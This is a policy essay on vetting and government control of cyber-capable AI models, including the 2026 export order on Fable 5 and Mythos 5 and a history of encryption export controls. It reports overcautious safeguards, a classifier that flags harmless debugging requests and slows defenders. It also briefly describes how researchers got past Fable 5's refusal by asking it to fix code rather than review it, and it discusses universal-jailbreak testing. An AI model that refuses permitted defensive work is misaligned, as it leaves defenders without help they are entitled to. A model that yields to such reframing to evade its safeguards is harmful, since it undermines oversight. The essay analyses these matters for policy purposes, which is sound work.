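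Publicly available models have also done much of this work. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The companies could move faster because they were fixing their own code. On a smaller scale, Brockman says the public GPT-5.6 Sol took 15 minutes to find 13 problems with his personal website, including a setting that would have let attackers forge emails from him. Fixing them took another hour. Defenders outside the programmes can evidently do a lot without the strongest model, so exclusion harms them less than critics sometimes suggest. Some of the flaws credited to restricted models might also have been found without them.

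Defenders also need a new head start with each new model. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, months after Mythos Preview had searched the same browser. Some may be in new code. But if the rest were already there when Mythos Preview searched, a stronger model can find flaws in a program that defenders have already cleaned up with an earlier one.

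### Who remains outside

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations in June, it said that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It chose organisations whose failure would affect very large numbers of people, which left most others out. Those left out still benefit when a browser or operating system they use gets a fix, since a hospital doesn't need Mythos to install an update. But Microsoft will not search the hospital's network for forgotten accounts or inspect software that the hospital's staff wrote.

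Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations run important systems, spend too little on security and cannot compete with banks for skilled staff. Until now many have been fairly safe because there were too few capable attackers to target them. Ee and Kraprayoon expect this protection to disappear as AI makes attacks cheaper.

Volunteer maintainers can apply to both companies as individuals, with the limits described above, but their larger problem is lack of time. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Better access to a model may just give these people more reports to read.

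Foreign governments depend on American companies and, increasingly, on Washington for access to the strongest models. By June, OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and a separate relationship with Britain. Other governments can apply, but all the partnerships so far are with wealthy allies of the United States. American local governments have also had trouble getting access. StateScoop reports that Anthropic's $15 million programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments covers its public models and is separate from Glasswing.

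Axios points out that these schemes give AI companies power over competition between security firms, which used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Published criteria limit this power better than private invitations do. But Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI judges applicants partly on how much they could help the wider security community.

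### Joining during an attack

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. This is a single case from the programme's early weeks, when it had only one level of access. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud now wait about five working days after Anthropic approves them. Neither company's rules mention an emergency route.

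A victim may also find the application difficult. An administrator has to submit it from the organisation's own account, and Anthropic requires a statement that certain security controls are in place. An organisation with an intruder on its network may not trust its administrator accounts, and may have just learned that its controls were not working. If Anthropic rejects the application, the organisation must wait seven days to apply again. Brockman advises organisations to get approved and practise with the tools before an incident.

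For a victim without approved access, the most practical alternative is to hire a firm that already has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as CrowdStrike, NCC Group and Accenture, and includes incident response in the work they can do. Anthropic also lets approved firms use Claude on a customer's behalf. The victim then needs no approval of its own, but it must be able to pay and to find a firm with available staff. Finding one may be hard if a single flaw exposes thousands of organisations in the same week, because many of them will call the same firms.

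### Sharing results without sharing the model

The companies mainly respond to complaints about reach by arguing that most organisations need a strong model's results, not direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer a model with their own instructions. A product that returns only a list of flaws and suggested patches is much harder to misuse. Since August, Anthropic's Enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 in this way without applying to the vetting programme.

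This works well for routine scanning but less well for investigating a break-in, where each answer raises a new question that nobody could have built into the product beforehand. A product that let customers ask the model such questions would need Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products of that kind. Advocates of open models have a point here, because a team with its own copy of a model can ask it whatever it likes.

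Both companies also subsidise use of their models. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, who can register their interest. But credits only pay for using the model. A water utility with one overworked IT manager also needs someone to read the results and make the changes without interrupting the water supply.

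### Promoting access actively

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to provide support that credits cannot. They base their proposal on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and distribution of Covid-19 vaccines, and divide the work into three stages.

Triage means deciding whom to help first. One method is to start with companies that protect many others, such as cloud and security providers, which is roughly what the partner programmes already do. The other is to start with energy, water, transport and communications, where a failure would do the most harm. The paper adds widely shared software to this list because a single flaw in it can expose several sectors at once.

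Translation means turning a model into a tool that a particular kind of organisation can use. National laboratories could provide simulated industrial control systems so that developers can test AI tools without endangering a real plant. A small precedent is UPGRADE, a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and fix flaws in hospital systems. Security companies have little reason to build for small and varied customers, so governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

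For the last stage, distribution, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, possibly through a national service programme. They want allied countries to get this help too, and think banks and pension funds might contribute because they would lose money if basic infrastructure failed.

This account of what is missing is convincing, but most of the help would arrive after the head start had ended. The paper estimates that open-weight models lag by about eight months and says that training skilled staff could take years. The help would still be useful then, because hospitals will need defending however good the attackers' models are. But the later stages don't require a restricted model, and the same engineers could install an open one.

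A government running such a programme would have to decide which sectors get access first and which foreign countries to include. The US government already takes part in similar decisions through its role in Anthropic's highest tier.

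## The case for government control, and the June 2026 export order

Under the vetting schemes, a company makes the final decision on nearly every applicant. People who want more government control agree that defenders need strong models, but they don't think a private business alone should decide who gets a tool that could help someone break into a bank or a power grid. In June 2026 the US government acted on this view by using export law to cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

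### Why a company should not decide alone

Intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out, for instance that a firm with perfect paperwork is a front for a foreign military. Officials often can't explain rejecting an applicant like this without exposing how they know. US export law allows for this through "is informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that they take effect immediately, without a public comment period.

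A developer also earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen. Tightening a filter annoys paying customers, while most of the damage from a missed attack falls on people who never bought the model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly". It took some safety measures despite their drawbacks, such as keeping users' data for 30 days, which customers disliked, but a developer that was falling behind a rival might not do the same.

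Governments can also respond to foreign states in ways a company can't. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to "distill" its models for competitors in authoritarian countries. Distillation means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. A company can close the accounts it catches, but it can't impose sanctions or negotiate with the government behind them.

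Anthropic accepts much of this. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four risks he wanted tested: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model if testing showed it was unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Both sides thought the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, so their dispute in June was mostly about evidence and procedure.

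These arguments are stronger for letting the government stop a release than for letting it approve individual customers. Officials may know which applicants work for a hostile state, but they have no special knowledge of which hospitals or software maintainers would use a model well.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and at first gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

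Alex Stamos, who organised the security leaders' letter against the order, told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a short piece of code showing that a flaw is real. He said that only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into complete attacks that ran without human help, and that a user could not give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug.

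Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only safeguards keep ordinary Fable 5 users from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore worried most about a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than a single answer. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and failed, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic published both results at launch and said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it would catch attackers before they succeeded.

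### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the launch. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

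Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Citizenship is a poor predictor of what someone will do with a model. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a security team in Canada lost access.

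The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Moussouris, of Luta Security, read the report because Anthropic had asked for her opinion. According to her, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

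Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The administration saw the episode very differently. Rozenshtein summarises the account of David Sacks, who attacked proposals for pre-release approval a month later. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable 5's guardrails, which made it possible to operate "a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused.

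Anthropic has the better evidence about what the researchers actually obtained. Its tests named the models, Moussouris independently described the behaviour as ordinary defensive work, and the government had not given Anthropic any written evidence when the order arrived. (Moussouris saw the paper only because Anthropic chose to share it, so she is not an entirely detached witness.)

The government's best argument is that officials could not know that evening what else the researchers' method might obtain. A simple change of wording had got past a filter on a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release without safeguards. That uncertainty might justify a short pause while engineers investigated, but it doesn't explain why the restriction applied only to foreigners, or why, as Rozenshtein reports, the government had no plans to control other models with comparable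 cyber abilities.

Some critics suspected that the order had a motive other than security. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and asked whether objective security concerns were behind the order. CEPA objected that the government had reviewed the model before launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. Commercial pressure can influence regulators too. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but outsiders can't rule that out because the order stated no reasons.

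### The terms on which access returned

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5 remained under export control.

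Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials were worried about unknown users, because Anthropic had already vetted the organisations using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available around the world the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic had restored it to some US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

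Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

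Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion, at least, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about than whether the guardrails had failed, though it would not have settled whether officials were right to fear something worse.

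### The security leaders' letter and the search for losses

More than 40 people had signed Stamos's letter by the Sunday evening after the order, including Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, and Paul Vixie, a prominent computer scientist. Moussouris signed it and also argued her own case on Luta Security's website. The signers complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Stamos added that China was using and stockpiling flaws of this kind, so American defenders were in a race to fix them.

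There is no published evidence of specific defensive work lost while the models were off. The signatories and Moussouris say that defence suffered, but they don't identify a flaw that went unfound, a patch that came late or a break-in that succeeded because of the order. Anthropic's account of those weeks doesn't list any specific losses either.

Some loss is still likely, though it would be hard to detect because undiscovered flaws leave no record. But the loss seems to have been modest for Fable 5 users. The model had been out for three days and already routed most security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. And if other models could do everything in the Amazon report, as the letter argued, defenders could use those instead.

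Glasswing partners had more to lose because they had access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The first organisations to regain access went without it for two weeks, and others waited longer.

The new classifier is the better-documented drawback, because Anthropic acknowledges it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the classifier slows defenders down. She also thinks the order pressured every American developer to add oversensitive guardrails to avoid being singled out next. This is plausible, but she gives no count of refused requests or delayed work.

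### Whether using a hosted model is an export

US export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer from abroad who works directly with a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense. It is much less clear that a customer does, because the customer types a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

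The department's earlier guidance suggests that a customer's use is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on remote access to software in the cloud. They concluded that such access is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the department lacks that power now.

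One of the government's two possible replies concerns distillation. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, giving access begins to resemble handing over the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Under export rules, giving a foreigner source code (the readable instructions that programmers write) is a deemed export, but giving out the finished program is not, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for an AI model.

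The other reply is that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Working instructions for a cyberattack might be information "necessary" to use an item that the rules already cover. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could work for particular dangerous outputs. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than a class of outputs, so it also blocked harmless uses of Fable 5, such as planning a holiday. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from the rest.

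Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about military intelligence use, but says that using the second power to restrict every foreigner has no precedent.

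Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein, writing before Lutnick's letter became public, called the authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review later called it "novel and uncertain". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down. The government lifted the controls a week later.

Whether remote access counts as an export matters to defenders who never used either model. Mayer Brown warns that if it does, the department could require licences for other cloud products, especially security tools that find flaws.

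### Why published weights are different

Export rules generally exempt software and information that anyone can obtain without restriction. Harvard Law Review connects this exemption to the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, and people made similar arguments about encryption code in the 1990s. The exemption is also practical, because a licence requirement works only on someone who still controls the item, and a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights.

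The Biden administration wrote the exception into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the first US export control on model weights. The rule covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, unless their developers had published the weights. Officials said that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models currently outweighed their risks. The rule also left out any closed model weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. As open models improved, the controls would have covered fewer closed ones.

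The rule never had much chance to work. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation". That left no specific control on model weights, so when the administration acted against Anthropic thirteen months later, it had to rely on more general powers.

As a result, the government has found it easier to act against the models that are easiest to supervise. Anthropic could monitor Fable 5, improve its filters and switch it off within hours. Lutnick could not have had an open-weight model switched off by sending a letter.

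### Voluntary review and the charge of licensing

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government would deal with new AI models. It set up a clearinghouse where companies could voluntarily share information about software flaws. It also called for a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", which officials would identify through classified tests. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a developer could give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

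This review comes before the partners get access, so it delays defenders along with everyone else. If open-weight models catch up in about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, a full 30-day review uses up roughly an eighth of the defenders' head start. That may be worth it if officials find a serious problem, but supporters of government control should take the delay into account.

The president's order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway, because it invoked no existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one. But companies soon had reason to doubt participation was optional. The government pulled Fable 5 on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published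 the same day, described the arrangement as a de facto involuntary approval system.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026) made the same charge in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, and noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI, which tests American models before release, and allied agencies that want early access to protect their own systems.

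"Licensing" accurately describes the pressure on developers, though not the law. No statute requires a developer to submit a model, but a developer that refuses knows the government can send it an export letter the same day. With a licence, a developer would at least know its legal position. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and still lost the model three days later. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without clear rules.

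Some supporters of government control dislike the arrangement for the same reason. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the president's order contained the beginnings of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Anthropic also wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. A statute with published tests, deadlines and appeals would address many of the complaints about the June export order and let security teams plan around a model's release. It would also give the government much firmer power to block a release.

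### Proposals for open-weight models

In 2026 some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The technology industry campaigned against the idea. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but argues that the industry's opposition went too far. It says developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights, and that the government's review should cover both open and closed models.

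For an open-weight model, the review would have to come before publication. A reviewer can approve a hosted model provisionally and change the terms later, as the government did with Mythos 5, but can't change the terms once a model's weights are public. That is a reason to test open-weight models more carefully, but it also makes a mistaken refusal more likely. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

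Such a review would probably face a court challenge. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

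Even a lawful and well-designed review would bind only developers within reach of US law. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls, though it can regulate AI better at home. A Chinese laboratory could still publish the kind of model that an American laboratory had to withhold, and defenders and attackers everywhere could download it. Pre-publication review would therefore be most protective while American models were well ahead of foreign open ones, and would do little once that lead was gone.

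## How the United States controlled encryption exports

US officials had a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s, because they could stop American companies from selling it abroad but could not stop foreigners from writing their own. Saxe and others cite what followed as proof that restriction fails. But officials loosened the restrictions in several steps before 2000, and an appeals court withdrew its best-known ruling against them.

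### Encryption as a munition

In the early Cold War, nearly all buyers of encryption were armed forces and governments. The United States put encryption on its Munitions List in 1954, alongside weapons, so anyone exporting it needed permission from the State Department. Civilian demand grew as banks began to send money electronically. In the mid-1970s the government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method with a 56-bit key that any company could build into its products. Encryption stayed on the list, and until 1983 companies needed an individual licence for each export.

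The main assessment from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested. The committee took evidence from officials and companies, and 13 of its 16 members were cleared to see classified material.

The State Department issued the licences, but the National Security Agency (NSA) judged how each product would affect national security. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so good encryption abroad made its work harder. Companies usually approached the agency before they applied. If its staff indicated that a product would not pass, the company weakened the product or didn't apply. Companies complained of long delays and refusals, but these could happen before an application was filed, so officials could still accurately report that they approved nearly every application within a few weeks.

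The NSA would not promise a licence for a product that did not exist yet, so a company had to pay for development before it knew whether it could export the result. The reasons for a refusal were sometimes classified, and no independent body heard appeals. Some companies criticised the system only in confidence, because they feared officials would hold public criticism against them when they next applied.

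The State Department could also block a sale that the NSA was willing to allow. Encryption was legally a munition, so sanctions on arms sales also applied to a bank's security software. In one case, the department delayed a US bank's shipment of encryption to a branch in China because of the country's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm.

Officials also controlled some software that contained no encryption but had a built-in interface for adding it. Without this rule, a company could have exported the rest of the program and left the customer to add a foreign encryption module.

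The controls also covered information about encryption. In 1980 the State Department warned researchers that they needed approval before giving foreigners "cryptologic technical data", even in a lecture or an informal discussion. It exempted basic theory and publication within the United States, but the National Research Council found that academics and companies were still unsure what the rules allowed. They did not know, for example, whether they could teach cryptography to a class that included foreign graduate students. Officials rarely enforced the controls on information.

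### The 40-bit allowance and export versions

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on mass-market software. If a product used one of two approved encryption methods, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key, the company could have it moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. After one review, the company no longer needed the State Department's permission for each sale.

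The product also had to prevent users from changing its encryption or the way it managed keys. Programs often use a second, slower kind of encryption to send each other the key for a conversation, and the rules limited keys for this second kind to 512 bits. The key lengths of the two kinds are not comparable because the methods work differently. The company had to encrypt a test message with a key from the State Department and return the correct result. The department published these conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

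The committee could find no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the 40-bit key protecting an order form sent by a Netscape web browser in its "secure" mode. The search took eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 computer. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. A 56-bit key has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as many possible values, so the same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all.

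A company that wanted to offer stronger encryption at home had to make two versions of its product. In the United States and Canada, Netscape sold a boxed browser that could use 128-bit keys. The version on its website was limited to 40-bit encryption because people abroad could download it. It generated a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 40.

Writing the second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and updating both cost much more. American information technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, so many sold the weak version everywhere, which left American customers with weaker encryption too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module and let its US customers replace it with a stronger one.

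### Exceptions for banks and other approved users

Banks got better terms from the start, through a written exemption that let companies export encryption of any strength if customers could use it only for banking or money transactions. Officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection, and banks were the main customers for encryption when officials wrote the exemption.

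For other uses, officials had an unwritten practice of usually licensing stronger encryption to two groups. The first was foreign offices and subsidiaries controlled by US companies, for their own use. The second was banks, insurers and stockbrokers, American or foreign, for internal messages and communications with other banks. Officials often approved 56-bit DES for these users, and sometimes longer keys.

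Because the practice was unwritten, a company could not be sure in advance that a customer qualified. One US technology company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts told it to expect a "rubber-stamp" approval, but more than a year later it was still waiting. A large bank also told the committee that if an American employee worked on its software in England, that software could become subject to US export rules.

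The government eased the rules for financial institutions again in late 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. But online banking created a new problem, because a bank's computers might have strong encryption while its customers abroad had export browsers, which limited the connection to weaker encryption.

From 1997, special server certificates solved this problem. A certificate is a file that proves a website's identity to a browser. A company such as VeriSign issues it after checking who runs the site. Netscape's and Microsoft's export browsers contained strong encryption that was normally switched off. When a customer visited a bank's website, the browser first used export-grade encryption and checked the certificate. If the certificate carried a special mark, the browser negotiated again and switched to 128-bit encryption. Otherwise, it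 kept using export-grade encryption.

So the certificate company had to vet only the bank, not its customers. The government first allowed these certificates for banks and later extended them to other approved businesses, such as online merchants. Small websites outside those groups could not give their foreign customers the same protection, even though the customers' browsers supported it.

### What each side argued

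Officials mainly wanted to protect foreign intelligence gathering. The appeals court ruling *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a State Department official who warned that encryption could hide military communications and those of terrorists and drug smugglers. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to eventually lose some of their ability to intercept messages. The controls were meant to delay that loss. They also gave the government detailed knowledge of American products and some influence over their design, because companies had to submit products for approval.

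The police and the FBI worried about encryption because a wiretap order is of little use if nobody can decrypt the call. Export controls did not restrict which encryption Americans could use at home, and the Clinton administration said it did not want a law restricting domestic use.

Companies argued that the rules cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. In 1993 the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion in American revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because a customer seldom tells a losing bidder why it lost. Companies also pointed out that weak encryption exposed their customers to industrial spies. If foreign competitors took over the market, the US government would also know less about the products people used and have less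 influence over them.

Both sides had evidence about the availability of foreign encryption. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign, and thought the foreign ones were about as good as American ones. In a study published in January 1996, the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software, such as word processors, with encryption built in.

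The two findings are compatible because the company counted every kind of encryption product, including many that did nothing but encrypt. A determined buyer could obtain one of those, but officials were more concerned about encryption that came with popular programs, which ordinary people would use without thinking about it. The National Research Council agreed that this difference mattered. It also examined brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British product, for example, accepted a single-character key. The Council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

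Cryptographers and civil libertarians argued that the controls violated the right to free speech, because a scientist needed the government's permission to publish a working encryption program online. They also thought people had a right to conversations that the government could not overhear. Neither argument depended on whether foreign products were available or how much money companies lost.

The National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and that its spread was inevitable in the long run. But it recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", because keeping some would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. It wanted 56-bit DES to become easy to export immediately, and the limit to rise as computers improved. Companies would have to give the government full technical details of their products in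 confidence.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

The Clinton administration hoped to allow strong encryption and still be able to wiretap. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for secure telephones. The chip used an 80-bit key, much longer than the export limit, but it gave the government a way to decrypt calls.

Each chip had its own permanent key. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two government agencies each held half of this key, so neither could use it alone. For every call, the phones set up a temporary key, and the chip sent an encrypted copy of it along with the conversation. Investigators with legal authorisation could obtain both halves of the permanent key, combine them and recover the temporary key.

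Critics objected that criminals would use something else and that a store of everyone's keys would obviously attract thieves. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could listen to. The NSA also kept the encryption method secret, so independent experts could not test it as they had tested DES.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the encryption without leaving the police a usable key. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to check the part of the message that carried the encrypted key, so a user could try random substitutes until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The chips would then encrypt the conversation normally, but investigators who intercepted it could not recover the key.

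Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had abandoned the chip by 1996, but it kept the idea of storing copies of users' keys. In August 1995 it proposed easing exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. In 1996 officials began to speak of "key recovery", a term that also covered other ways of giving the government access.

### The 1996 order and the 56-bit concession

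Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), an executive order of 15 November, set the terms for moving non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. This seemed like a victory for the companies because, for most goods on its list, the Commerce Department had to meet deadlines, give specific grounds for a refusal and consider whether similar goods were available abroad.

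Clinton removed most of these advantages for encryption. He declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that the government could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing secrets. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability, but did not have to approve an export because of it. The order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a role in reviewing licences.

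| | Munitions List | Commerce list, most goods | Commerce list, encryption after 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days | 90 days, but none once a case reached the president |
| Grounds for refusal | The national interest, broadly defined | Specific grounds, such as likely diversion to a banned country | National security or foreign policy interests |
| Foreign availability | Officials could ignore it | Officials had to consider it | Officials could ignore it |
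| Review by a judge | No | Yes | No |

The treatment of foreign availability mattered because companies had spent years collecting evidence of foreign products, and the usual Commerce rules would have given that evidence legal weight. Under the order, the government could refuse a company a licence even if the company showed that a customer in Germany could buy the same product from a local supplier.

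The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) took effect on 30 December and let companies export 56-bit products for two years after a one-time review. In return, a company had to submit a plan to develop or sell products with key recovery. The bureau defined these as products that let officials with legal authority read the data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". Every six months, the company had to show that it was meeting the plan's milestones, or it would lose its permission to export the 56-bit products.

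Products that already had key recovery faced looser rules. After a review, companies could export them to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. A review of the 40-bit products could take as little as seven days.

Earlier that year, the National Research Council had recommended making 56-bit products easy to export, but without tying this to key recovery. The administration used the concession to make companies build key recovery systems, which few customers had asked for. The 56-bit limit was also becoming outdated. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

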